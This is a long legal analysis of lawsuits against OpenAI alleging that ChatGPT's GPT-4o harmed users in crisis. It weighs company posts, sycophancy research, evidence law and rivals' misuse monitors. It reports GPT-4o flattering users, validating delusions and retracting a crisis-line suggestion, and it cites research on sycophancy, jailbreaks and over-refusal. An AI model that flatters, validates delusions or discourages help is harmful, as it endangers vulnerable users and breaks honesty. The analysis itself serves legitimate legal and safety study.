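| 21 March | OpenAI publishes its study of emotional use |
| About 28 March | Lines attempts suicide |
| 11 April | Adam Raine dies |
| Late April | OpenAI releases a flattering update to GPT-4o, withdraws it within days and explains why on 29 April |
| 2 July | Alice Carrier dies |
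| 26 August | OpenAI writes that its safeguards are less reliable in long conversations |
| 3 October | OpenAI updates ChatGPT's default model, by then a version of GPT-5 |
| 27 October | OpenAI publishes figures on users in distress |

According to Lines, the March study found that people who used ChatGPT for emotional expression tended to be lonelier and more isolated, especially if they were prone to attachment. OpenAI could hardly have redesigned GPT-4o in the week between the study's publication and his suicide attempt. But it presumably had the results before publication, and discovery could show how long before.

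The study is evidence that OpenAI knew of a somewhat different risk, since it concerned loneliness and Lines suffered from mania. He argues that isolation can bring on manic episodes, a link a psychiatrist would have to explain to the jury. The study did not test a remedy, so it offers little evidence that a safer design was feasible. The correlation it found does not prove causation, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Lines also complains that OpenAI had never studied emotional attachment before. That supports an argument that the company should have looked for the danger, but weakens any argument that it already knew.

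An older document may better help Lines show what OpenAI knew. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o, published in August 2024, more than seven months before he was hurt, had a section on emotional reliance. It reported that some early users had written to the model in ways that suggested a bond, and it called for further study.

The April post concerns sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate users when it should not. Carrier's mother and Lines both quote OpenAI's statement that GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". OpenAI was explaining what had gone wrong "in this update", which it was withdrawing. Lines attempted suicide about a month before that update, and Adam Raine died two weeks before it.

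The rollback doesn't give Lines or Raine a safer design to point to, because it returned users to an earlier version of GPT-4o, presumably close to the one both had used. They can argue that the update exaggerated an existing fault, and their chat logs may support this, but the post doesn't establish it.

The dates are more favourable for Carrier. She died nine weeks after OpenAI had publicly described the problem, so the company can't say it was unaware of sycophancy. The rollback also showed that OpenAI could change the model's behaviour within days. But she died while using a version from which OpenAI had supposedly removed the fault. Her mother alleges that updates between April and July strengthened ChatGPT's memory and made its replies feel more personal. An expert would need to compare those versions and show that the harmful tendency had survived.

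The August post is more useful on causation. OpenAI wrote that its safeguards "work more reliably in common, short exchanges" and that after many messages ChatGPT might give an answer that breaches them. The alleged facts fit this description fairly well. Lines talked to GPT-4o for weeks, and Raine's parents say that their son's use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The post gives the jury OpenAI's own plausible account of how a model that normally suggests a helpline could stop doing so.

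The post does not show when OpenAI discovered the weakness. The company wrote that it had learned of the weakness "over time", which could mean before March 2025 or after July. Internal test results would show when it did. The post also doesn't identify a remedy that was available earlier. A plaintiff might suggest limiting the length of conversations, or starting a new one after signs of distress, but would have to prove separately that this would have worked.

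### The October figures and the "27%"

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) described work with more than 170 mental health experts. The company reported that its changes to ChatGPT had produced 65 to 80 per cent fewer responses that fell short of its desired behaviour. It also estimated that 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent.

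With 800 million weekly users, those percentages come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. Lines's lawyers miscalculated the first figure as approximately 800,000. After October 2025, OpenAI could hardly argue that users in crisis were too rare to plan for. But the figures do not show what the company knew in March. They also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone ill, since many of these people would have been in distress anyway.

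Foreseeing that some users will be in crisis is also different from foreseeing what a particular user will do. OpenAI relies on that difference in a Florida suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

Lines's complaint states that OpenAI's "own expert evaluators" found that its models behaved as desired only 27 per cent of the time in challenging mental health conversations. It infers that GPT-4o was probably giving unsafe or undesirable replies the other 73 per cent of the time.

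The original post does not support this. OpenAI reported that the previous version of GPT-5 scored 27 per cent on an automated evaluation and that the October update scored 92 per cent. The complaint is wrong about who did the evaluating, and it applies a GPT-5 score to GPT-4o. OpenAI released that GPT-5 model more than four months after Lines's suicide attempt, and the complaint itself says that the evaluated models came later. OpenAI had also chosen difficult conversations for the test, so the score does not measure how often ChatGPT failed in ordinary ones.

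In a separate exercise, human experts reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39 to 52 per cent fewer problematic answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. Lines would do better to use this comparison, because it concerns the model he used.

Even so, OpenAI's figures create a problem for the plaintiff on causation. In conversations about psychosis and other serious mental health symptoms, the newer model gave 39 per cent fewer bad replies than GPT-4o, so about 61 of every 100 would have remained. On that average alone, any particular bad reply would more likely than not have remained bad. For conversations about suicide the reduction was 52 per cent, which slightly favours the plaintiff. The averages don't decide the matter, since a conversation contains many replies and one sensible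 answer early on might have changed the rest. The best evidence would come from an expert who ran the plaintiff's own conversations through the safer version repeatedly and counted how often the outcome changed.

Lines has one piece of evidence that comes close to this. On 30 October 2025 he again asked ChatGPT to let him speak with God, and this time it declined to "role-play or impersonate a divine being". Lines argues that OpenAI therefore had the tools to prevent his delusions "all along", but a safeguard that worked in October may not have been available in March. OpenAI would have to say when it began work on the safeguard and what obstacles it faced, and those answers are in its internal files.

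It is also uncertain which model wrote the October reply. Lines attributes it to GPT-4o, but OpenAI had begun testing a system that could send individual messages on sensitive subjects to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described the system in a September statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2025). If another model wrote the reply, it is weak evidence that OpenAI could have retrained GPT-4o. But it would suggest another alternative design, in which GPT-4o handled everyday conversation and a more careful model took over when the subject became dangerous. GPT-5 did not exist in March 2025, but OpenAI had been offering reasoning models since 2024.

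### The copyright comparison

Lines most emphasizes an alternative design in which ChatGPT would have ended the conversation. To show that this was feasible, he argues that OpenAI "will stop conversations to protect book publishers from copyright infringement" and could have done the same for him.

The comparison proves little more than that OpenAI can detect some kinds of request and block the result. Refusing to reproduce a book or an image is different from ending the conversation, because the user can carry on and ask for something else. Copyright requests are also easier to recognize. Someone who wants a chapter of a novel will usually name the novel, and software can compare the output with the text. Lines, by contrast, wrote that he wanted to "come home" and was going "offline". Anybody who had followed the conversation for weeks would have been alarmed, but a filter that examined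 those messages one at a time might have failed to flag them.

Mistakes also do more harm. A user loses very little if ChatGPT wrongly refuses to provide a song lyric, but a desperate person may be worse off if the conversation suddenly closes. Lull's experts made a similar argument when they said a seat belt would have trapped the loader's driver.

The plaintiffs have better evidence than the copyright evidence. Lines alleges that OpenAI's moderation software already scored every message in real time for several kinds of risk and compared the scores with thresholds for action. If self-harm was one of those risks, OpenAI was already checking for the relevant danger in the product at issue. The remaining dispute would be about what OpenAI should have done when a score was high.

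The Raines go further and allege that OpenAI had used a safer rule and dropped it. In their account, ChatGPT refused outright to discuss self-harm when it launched in 2022. On 8 May 2024, five days before the launch of GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to "provide a space for users to feel heard and understood" and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025 it removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content and told the model to "take extra care in risky situations".

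If the Raines can prove this, they won't need a research paper to show that a refusal rule was feasible, because OpenAI would have run one in ChatGPT for about a year and a half and would know how much it reduced use. Like the guard and riving knife in Dixon's case, the old rule is a modest alternative that is fairly easy to prove.

OpenAI can answer that a flat refusal is a bad way to treat someone thinking about suicide. Its later work with mental health experts aimed to calm conversations and guide people towards professional care, and a jury may well prefer that approach. But OpenAI had options besides refusing and carrying on. It could have trained ChatGPT to keep talking while declining to discuss methods or to speak as God, or sent the worst conversations to a human reviewer.

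Carrier's chats include an example of such a middle course. In March 2024, before GPT-4o, she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT suggested a helpline, therapy and a safety plan. Shortly before her death, she objected to crisis lines, and GPT-4o withdrew the suggestion and agreed that calling one could "feel downright dangerous". The earlier model may therefore itself be an alternative design. Her mother's lawyers would have to show that the change of model caused the different response, because the later conversation was also longer and Carrier had pushed back.

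### Safety reports as a defence

OpenAI also uses its publications in its own defence, citing its published safety scorecard in its *Raine* answer as proof of care. The scorecard is relevant to negligence because testing models and reporting the results makes a developer look more careful. It matters less to a design-defect claim, since care is no defence under *Barker*.

A scorecard's value as evidence depends on whether its tests covered the danger that injured the plaintiff. GPT-4o's system card included ratings for cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and model autonomy. A jury can't learn from a low rating for biological threats how the model behaves over months of conversation with a depressed teenager. Tests of single messages about self-harm would be more relevant. But OpenAI has since acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges, so the Raines could reply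 that the company had tested ChatGPT under the easiest conditions.

Relying on published assurances carries another risk. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the state attorneys general who sued in October 2026 mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety. A scorecard that leaves out an important danger could help the states argue that OpenAI misled the public.

### What the jury may hear

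A publication helps the plaintiffs only if the judge admits it as evidence. Courts generally exclude hearsay, a statement made outside court and offered to prove what it asserts. Federal and California law make an exception for a party's own statements when the opposing side offers them. The plaintiffs can therefore use OpenAI's posts and system cards against it without calling the employees who wrote them to testify. The judge may still exclude a document that would unfairly prejudice the jury.

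The exception doesn't let OpenAI introduce its own scorecard to prove that its tests went well. OpenAI would normally need to prove that through a witness the plaintiffs could cross-examine.

Under the federal rules, a paper by individual researchers counts against their employer if it concerns matters within their jobs. California generally requires that the researchers had authority to speak for the company. A study on OpenAI's own website should qualify, but a researcher's personal blog might not. OpenAI can also insist that the jury hear relevant context, such as the words "in this update" if Lines's lawyers read out the April admission about flattery.

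Federal Rule of Evidence 407 limits the use of subsequent remedial measures, which are safety improvements made after the plaintiff's injury. The concern is that companies will hesitate to fix their products if juries treat every repair as an admission of fault. A plaintiff can't use such a measure to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The judge may admit it for another purpose, such as proving that a precaution was feasible, if the defendant disputes feasibility. A defendant can often keep the evidence out by conceding feasibility, but then the plaintiff no longer has to prove it.

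Section 1151 of California's Evidence Code is narrower. It excludes later measures as proof of "negligence or culpable conduct" and does not mention defects. In *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974), a man injured in an off-road vehicle blamed its aluminium gear box. The company switched to malleable iron after the accident, and he wanted to use the change as evidence. The Supreme Court of California held that section 1151 did not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a company that sells thousands of vehicles will not leave a dangerous part in all of them, and risk more lawsuits, just to keep evidence of an improvement out of one trial. The argument seems at least as strong for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

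The October changes came after all three injuries, but under *Ault*, Lines and the Raines can still use them to support their design-defect claims. They can also use the April rollback, although it does little to help them. The judge would tell jurors not to treat either as proof of negligence, though jurors may find that hard. Carrier's mother does not need *Ault* to use the rollback, because it came before her daughter's death. She can also offer it as proof of negligence, and could do so in federal court too.

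OpenAI's statements about a problem are easier to admit as evidence than the steps it took to fix it. Federal courts have generally held that an analysis of an accident is not itself a remedial measure, even if it leads to one. On that view, a judge could let the jury hear OpenAI's August statement about long conversations but exclude the safeguards that the company announced with it.

The dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product also affects what evidence the plaintiffs can use, because *Ault*'s exception applies only to strict liability claims. If Judge Schulman decides that ChatGPT is a service, section 1151 will prevent the plaintiffs from using the October changes to prove fault. They could use those changes only for a more limited purpose, such as rebutting a claim by OpenAI that nothing safer had been feasible.

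## Sycophancy research: whether published papers amount to a usable alternative design

The plaintiffs suing OpenAI can also use research from outside the company to show that a less sycophantic ChatGPT was feasible. Researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities had been publishing on sycophancy since 2022, and two teams had published ways of reducing it before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. Both teams tested their methods on short, quiz-like questions, which are very different from weeks of conversation with a user who believes he is Jesus.

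### How a chatbot learns to flatter

To build a chatbot, developers train a model to predict text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. Most then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. Developers train a second model, the preference model, to predict these choices, then train the chatbot to produce answers that the preference model scores highly. If people tend to choose answers that agree with them, the chatbot learns to agree with users.

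Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found some evidence that people prefer answers that match their beliefs. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from an Anthropic dataset on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest, although no single feature changed the probability that an answer was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal. The preference model behind Anthropic's Claude 2 favoured the truth less reliably. When a user stated a misconception, it scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake did better, but for the hardest misconceptions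 the model still preferred the flattering answer 45 per cent of the time.

OpenAI described a similar problem in its own training in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Its April 2025 update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

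However, human approval may not be the main cause of sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy in three small open models after each stage of training. The models' sycophancy scores after fine-tuning on example answers were already at least 92 per cent of their scores after preference training. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) found that people who rated answers in three large datasets favoured agreement only slightly, and often when the user was right.

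If GPT-4o's sycophancy developed in the same way, OpenAI would find it harder to argue that ChatGPT flattered people only because they like flattery, since a developer chooses the example answers used in training. But a plaintiff who proposed changing only the feedback stage would then have picked the wrong alternative design.

### What OpenAI could have read, and when

In December 2022, Perez and colleagues reported from tests on Anthropic's models that larger models were more likely to repeat a user's stated views and that training on human feedback did not fix this. In August 2023, *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues) found that larger Google models were also more sycophantic, and proposed a remedy. Two months later, Sharma and colleagues reported on five AI assistants, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The assistants praised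 an argument more warmly if the user liked it, and sometimes abandoned correct answers when the user asked "Are you sure?" GPT-4 was the most resistant to users' wrong suggestions, but it was still sometimes swayed by them. In March 2024, two months before GPT-4o was released, *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (Chua, Rees and colleagues) proposed another remedy.

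OpenAI could therefore hardly claim that nobody had warned it about sycophancy. It wrote in May 2025 that it had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while". One footnote in Wei and colleagues' paper helps the defence, since it mentions preliminary experiments in which ChatGPT and Google's Bard showed no significant sycophancy. However, results from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 superseded that finding within two months.

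Two papers from late 2024 add little. Wang (2024), in *Mitigating Sycophancy in Decoder-Only Transformer Architectures*, tried a synthetic-data remedy using GPT-4o, but tested it on only 100 true-or-false questions. Papadatos and Freedman, as summarized in *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026), trained a simple detector to find signs of sycophancy inside a reward model and used it to penalize flattering answers, which worked in several open-source models.

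None of these studies involved a user in distress. They show that OpenAI should have expected ChatGPT to endorse a wrong answer in a quiz. A plaintiff would have to persuade the jury that a careful company would have seen the connection between that behavior and endorsing a user's delusions. Most of the research that makes this connection appeared after the spring 2025 injuries.

### Two remedies from before GPT-4o

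Wei and colleagues wanted a model to learn that the truth of a claim does not depend on who believes it. They took labelled examples from 17 public datasets and turned each into a true or false claim, such as the claim that "this movie is great" expresses a positive sentiment. To each claim they added the opinion of an invented professor, who sometimes agreed and sometimes disagreed. They then removed every claim the model had judged wrongly without the professor, because it could not learn to keep a correct answer it did not have. They fine-tuned the model on the remaining examples, mixed with some ordinary training data.

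The researchers tested the extra training on four Google models. On questions about politics, philosophy and language research, it made the models repeat the user's opinion between 4.7 and 10 per cent less often. The researchers also tested the models on 2,500 obviously false sums, such as 1 + 1 = 956446. Before the extra training, the models tended to agree with a user who endorsed the sum. Afterwards, the three larger models almost always disagreed, but the smallest always agreed.

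Chua and colleagues used a method called consistency training, which does not require anyone to know the right answers. They gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo multiple-choice questions and kept its step-by-step answers. They then added a line in which the user suggested a randomly chosen option, and fine-tuned the model to give its original answer anyway. They used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, with 10,000 such examples and 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve the model's general abilities.

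The test used 600 questions from datasets not used in training. The original model chose a particular wrong answer 23 percentage points more often if the user had suggested it. Consistency training reduced that gap to 3 points. Extra training on the plain questions alone reduced it to 16 points, so most of the improvement came from consistency training. The method also reduced how often the model abandoned a correct answer when asked "Are you sure?", from 50 to 17 per cent.

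Google DeepMind later tried the same method on a stronger commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) reported that Gemini resisted users' wrong suggestions 86 per cent of the time before training and 89.2 per cent after. Google's smaller Gemma models improved by about 10 to 13 percentage points.

The team also tried direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. It raised the smallest Gemma model's score from 48.9 to 72 per cent but lowered Gemini's from 86 to 73. This is very useful to a defendant because it shows that a remedy can work well in a small model but make a large one worse.

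By then OpenAI had its own remedy, described in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which was to score answers for sycophancy and use the scores as a reward in training. GPT-5's main model scored 64 per cent lower for sycophancy than the latest GPT-4o on a fixed set of messages. In early measurements on real traffic, sycophancy was 69 per cent less common in replies to free users and 75 per cent less common in replies to paying users.

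Four of the five questions about an alternative design get these answers:

| | Wei and colleagues | Chua and colleagues | Irpan and colleagues | GPT-5's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Known before spring 2025?** | Yes, August 2023 | Yes, March 2024 | The method, but not these results | OpenAI published it in August 2025 |
| **Did it work in this product?** | Tested only on Google's research models | Tested on an older OpenAI model | Tested on a rival's models | Worked in ChatGPT, but in GPT-4o's successor |
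| **Cost** | Up to six hours on 512 chips | 20,000 training examples | About one point on Gemini's general-knowledge score | Not published |
| **New dangers** | The smallest model always agreed with false sums | None of eight other biases got worse | Needless refusals, in separate runs against misuse | GPT-5 did worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech, for unclear reasons |

The evidence available before Lines and Raine came to harm is from models other than ChatGPT, and the evidence from ChatGPT came afterward. A plaintiff would have to combine the two, using the earlier papers to show that OpenAI should have been looking for a remedy and GPT-5 to show that it could find one. The combination is fairly persuasive. OpenAI already trained its models with several reward signals, so adding one for sycophancy was a modest change, and it published the results only about four months after the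 harm. But because GPT-5 was a new model, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the improvement came from the new reward.

No column answers the fifth question, whether the design would have prevented a particular person's injury.

### What a less agreeable chatbot costs

The computing cost looks small for a company of OpenAI's size. A bigger drawback could be that people like the product less. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on personal quarrels with 1,604 people. Participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were 13 per cent more willing to use the model again. The sycophantic answers also made them more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to make amends.

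OpenAI could cite this as a loss of usefulness, but a jury might well see the sycophantic version's extra appeal as part of the danger. The comparison is also a poor guide to how a better ChatGPT would behave. In the live experiment, the researchers instructed the "non-sycophantic" version of GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", which no plaintiff is proposing as a design for a commercial product.

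Training against sycophancy might also make a model refuse harmless requests. When Irpan and colleagues used consistency training against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules, Gemini also answered fewer harmless requests that looked suspicious. On one test, the share it answered fell from 98.1 to 73.1 per cent. The researchers expected that adding ordinary examples to the training would fix this. They did not test for refusals after the sycophancy training, so a defendant could not assume that it has the same effect.

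Lost warmth worries me less as a commercial matter than as a safety one.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) found that training for warmth led to more errors, especially when users stated false beliefs. *FIGS* (2026), a test built on ten-turn conversations, found that leading models either drifted into sycophancy or over-corrected into "robotic detachment". A cold reply could itself harm someone thinking about suicide. The title of *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) suggests that suppressing sycophancy can also make a model too stubborn.

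Newer methods seem to reduce these drawbacks. *SWAY* (Bhalla and Gligorić, 2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helped moderately and sometimes backfired. Having the model consider what it would answer if the user had assumed the opposite brought sycophancy close to zero in six models, and the models still responded to genuine evidence. In *Pressure, What Pressure?* (Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues, 2026), rewarding resistance to pressure separately from factual accuracy reduced one kind of sycophancy by up to 17 points. *AI Psychosis* (2026) describes an intervention that works while the chatbot is running and needs no retraining. Results still vary by model. In *Disentangling Robustness and Sycophancy in Multilingual LLMs* (2026), the best single remedy cut sycophancy by 27 to 34 points in a Qwen model but by only 16 to 18 in a GPT model. These papers came too late for Lines,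 Raine or Carrier, but people injured in 2027 will be able to cite them.

### From a benchmark to one person's injury

The New Jersey Courts quote a Restatement comment that calls for an alternative that "would have reduced or prevented plaintiff's harm". A benchmark instead measures the average result over many test questions.

Suppose that a method removes 60 per cent of harmful validation on a benchmark, and that a plaintiff received three harmful replies. If the method works equally well on every reply, and its success on one does not affect the others, the chance of preventing the injury depends on how the replies caused it:

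| How the replies caused the injury | Chance that the method prevents it |
|---|---|
| One particular reply caused it | 60% |
| It took all three | 1 − 0.4³ = 94% |
| Any one of them was enough | 0.6³ = 22% |

The civil standard is more likely than not, so the same benchmark result could win the case or lose it.

The method is also unlikely to work equally well in every kind of conversation. Suppose 80 per cent of the harmful replies in the benchmark come from short exchanges, where the method removes 70 per cent of them, and the rest come from long conversations, where it removes only 20 per cent. The average reduction is 60 per cent (0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 20), but for a plaintiff who talked to the chatbot for months, the chance that the method would have prevented even a single decisive reply is 20 per cent.

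The evidence is thinnest for long conversations. Most published tests involve a single question or a few rounds of argument. *SPINE* (2026) tests longer conversations than most, but only up to 25 turns. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the chats of 19 people who reported psychological harm, and found signs of sycophancy in more than 80 per cent of the chatbots' messages.

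Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026), in *DelusionEval*, came closer to the experiment a plaintiff needs. They took 589 passages from the chats of 18 people who had experienced delusions, replayed each one up to a message from the user, and had a different model write the next reply. An automated grader checked the reply for harmful behaviour. Adding 350 earlier messages raised the rate at which a model failed to discourage self-harm from 30 to 41.1 per cent, so a short test can make a model look safer than it is.

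One of their comparisons could help the ChatGPT plaintiffs. GPT-4o gave delusional replies 50.3 per cent of the time, compared with 32.3 per cent for GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released earlier. OpenAI had therefore already built and sold a model that did better on this measure. But the reduction is only 36 per cent, so on average most of the delusional replies would remain. GPT-4 Turbo also discouraged harm in only 13.2 per cent of the relevant replies, compared with 25 per cent in the original chats. The much newer GPT-5.4 gave 69 per cent fewer delusional replies than GPT-4o, but it did not exist when the plaintiffs were hurt.

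An expert should compare the other models with GPT-4o's score when the researchers ran it again, which was 50.3 per cent, rather than with the original chats, in which 86.2 per cent of the replies were delusional. GPT-4o had written most of those original replies, but the researchers chose the passages because they were harmful, and a second attempt will usually look better than a first attempt chosen for going badly. Comparing against the original chats therefore makes every other model look like a huge improvement.

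The replays also never fed a new reply back into the conversation, so they cannot show whether a sensible answer in January would have changed what the user wrote in March. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) follows 10,000 whole conversations at each level of sycophancy and finds that more sycophancy leads to more delusional spirals. But the users are simulated, so the result supports the general claim that sycophancy causes delusions but does not prove that it caused any particular person's delusions.

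### Whether the plaintiff has to build it

Courts have not always required a working prototype, and Osorio won without one. Under a comment to section 2 of the Restatement (Third), a qualified expert's testimony can be enough if it reasonably supports the conclusion that the alternative was practical at the time of sale. In *General Motors Corp. v. Sanchez* (1999), the Supreme Court of Texas held that the family of a man killed by his pickup truck did not have to build and test a new transmission. This leniency has limits, as shown by the case of Dixon, whose expert had not tested the brake in a saw like his.

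A plaintiff suing OpenAI has a better excuse than Dixon had for the missing tests. Only OpenAI has every version of GPT-4o that users talked to, the training data, and the records of what it tried. It could retrain one of those versions with a published method and measure the result. The plaintiff can request the results in discovery if OpenAI has already done this, and a jury may wonder why if it has not.

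The argument is stronger in California under *Barker*, which requires the company to justify its design. Lines would need to show that GPT-4o's sycophancy was a substantial factor in his suicide attempt, but not that consistency training would have removed enough of that sycophancy. The benchmark problem is therefore less serious under *Barker* than under the Restatement. If the court decides that ChatGPT is a service, *Barker* would not apply and the problem would remain in full.

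OpenAI can reply that nobody specifies a model's behaviour line by line. An engineer can fit a riving knife to a table saw without affecting its motor, whereas extra training can change how a model behaves on unrelated subjects. The results are also hard to predict. Chua and colleagues averaged eight training runs to smooth out the variation between them. OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 update looked beneficial individually but caused problems together.

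This is a good answer to the assumption that an 86 per cent improvement in GPT-3.5 would have carried over to GPT-4o, but a weaker answer to the claim that OpenAI should have measured sycophancy and adjusted the training until it fell. OpenAI itself wrote that the choice and weighting of reward signals "shapes the behavior we get at the end of training". It also admitted that its pre-deployment checks included no test for sycophancy, although Sharma and colleagues had released theirs in October 2023. The plaintiffs could base a negligence claim on that omission if they can show that a bad score would have led OpenAI to act.

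Engineers specify some features directly, including memory. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a profile of the user just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 models. OpenAI had noticed that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a general effect. Carrier's mother, who blames updates that strengthened ChatGPT's memory, could propose a version without them. The measured effect is modest, but OpenAI could hardly argue that it did not know how to build that version.

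### How an outside paper reaches the jury

Most of the researchers who wrote these papers will not be in court, so a paper is hearsay if a lawyer offers it to prove that a method works. It is not hearsay if the lawyer offers it only to show that OpenAI could have known about the method. The judge can then tell jurors to use the paper only to decide when OpenAI could have known.

The plaintiff will normally need an expert to prove that a method works. In federal court, the learned-treatise exception in Rule 803(18) allows a lawyer to read passages from a paper to the jury as evidence that those passages are true. An expert must have relied on the paper or been questioned about it in cross-examination, and either an expert or the judge must recognize it as a reliable authority. The jury does not receive the paper itself as an exhibit.

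California has no exception that broad. Section 1341 of its Evidence Code covers scientific books only on "facts of general notoriety and interest", and a new way of training chatbots probably wouldn't qualify. An expert may still rely on papers and explain what researchers in the field generally know, and a lawyer may confront the other side's expert with a reliable publication, so a San Francisco jury would probably learn about consistency training from a witness.

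The judge must first decide whether that witness may testify. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that the opinion more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Since *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), federal judges have considered whether anyone has tested the method, how often it goes wrong, and whether it has passed peer review and is accepted in the field. California judges exclude speculative opinions under *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012).

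An expert who concluded from a benchmark alone that Lines would have been safe would risk exclusion. An expert who had replayed Lines's own conversations through GPT-4o and a retrained version would have much stronger evidence, but OpenAI's lawyers would ask who had graded the replies. In *DelusionEval*, Moore and colleagues used an automated grading method that agreed with human judgments 77.9 per cent of the time, and a judge would notice that error rate. With only one person's conversations to assess, an expert could instead have psychiatrists grade the replies without telling them which model had written each one.

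## Safeguards at competing AI companies as evidence

A plaintiff who relies on a research paper needs an expert to explain why the method would have worked outside the laboratory. Much of that explanation is unnecessary if a rival company already uses the method with its customers, because the rival has been able to afford it and presumably considers its errors acceptable.

Since June 2026, Anthropic has used a safeguard called self-assessment to look for misuse of its Claude models. After each reply, Claude receives a short instruction to assess whether the conversation involves a harmful request, what kind of harm it involves, and how urgently a person should review it. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on Claude Fable 5, the method flagged 78 per cent of the conversations that a stronger classifier considered potentially harmful,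 and 94 per cent of the high-priority ones, with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. It takes little extra compute, because the model has already processed the conversation and has to write only a few more words. Anthropic has run the method for months, which makes it hard for a competitor to argue that no company would accept it in practice, as one could have if Anthropic had published only test scores.

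The competitor could still point out that self-assessment improves as models improve, so a weaker model might do it badly. A false-positive rate of 1 per cent can also mean a great deal of work for reviewers. If 1 in every 1,000 conversations is harmful, then out of a million conversations, self-assessment would catch 780 of the 1,000 harmful ones and wrongly flag 9,990 others, so only about one flag in fourteen would be right. Reviewers can start with the high-priority flags, but a review the next day may be too late to prevent an injury.

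Detailed evidence about a rival's safeguard is in the rival's files. The rival is not a party to the case, but the plaintiff can subpoena it for documents and testimony. The rival will probably object that the details would help competitors copy the safeguard and help users get around it, and a judge may limit what the rival has to hand over.

### What is done and what can be done

The leading California decision on evidence about competitors arose from a pickup truck accident. On a rainy day in April 2010, William Kim lost control of his 2005 Toyota Tundra on a mountain road and went over an embankment, which left him quadriplegic. He argued that the truck should have come with vehicle stability control, which brakes individual wheels when a vehicle starts to skid. His expert put the cost at $300 to $350 per truck. Toyota had already made the system standard on some of its SUVs, and one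 of its engineers had recommended doing the same for the Tundra, but Toyota sold it as an optional extra. Its product planning manager testified that pickup buyers cared about price and were not interested in stability control, and that no competitor offered it on a 2005 pickup, even as an option. The jury found for Toyota.

In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), Kim argued that the jury should not have heard what other manufacturers did, but the Supreme Court of California upheld the verdict. Justice Leondra Kruger distinguished evidence of custom, or "what *is* done", from evidence of the state of the art, or "what *can* be done". In a strict liability case, a manufacturer can't use custom to show that it behaved reasonably, because the whole industry may be selling a defective product. But custom may help jurors judge the trade-offs in a design, since competitors may have chosen their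 designs after researching safety, cost and usefulness. The side offering the evidence must first show that it bears on causation or on one of the *Barker* factors, such as feasibility. The judge may still exclude it as misleading. If the judge admits it and the other side asks, the judge must tell jurors what they may use it for.

The same rule lets a plaintiff show that a defendant's product lacks a safety feature that is standard elsewhere. Kruger thought this might be the more common situation, and noted that Kim himself had asked the jury to compare pickups with SUVs. This comparison doesn't settle the case either, because the other manufacturers may be paying for a tiny gain in safety, or the defendant's design may make the feature redundant.

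Justice Dato, who agreed with the result, thought industry custom was better evidence for plaintiffs than for defendants. Other companies' use of a safeguard shows that it is feasible, but its absence from all their products does not prove the defendant's design was sound. Dato compared relying on custom to telling jurors that a product had won an award without explaining the criteria, and would have admitted a defendant's evidence of custom only if the competitors had actually weighed the risks and benefits. This seems right, and it matters for AI, where companies release competing models within weeks of each other and may leave out a safeguard simply because nobody has had time to build it. The majority also referred to competitors' "independent" decisions. If saw makers had agreed to reject SawStop's brake, as SawStop alleged, their failure to adopt it would have been very weak evidence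 about whether the brake was practical.

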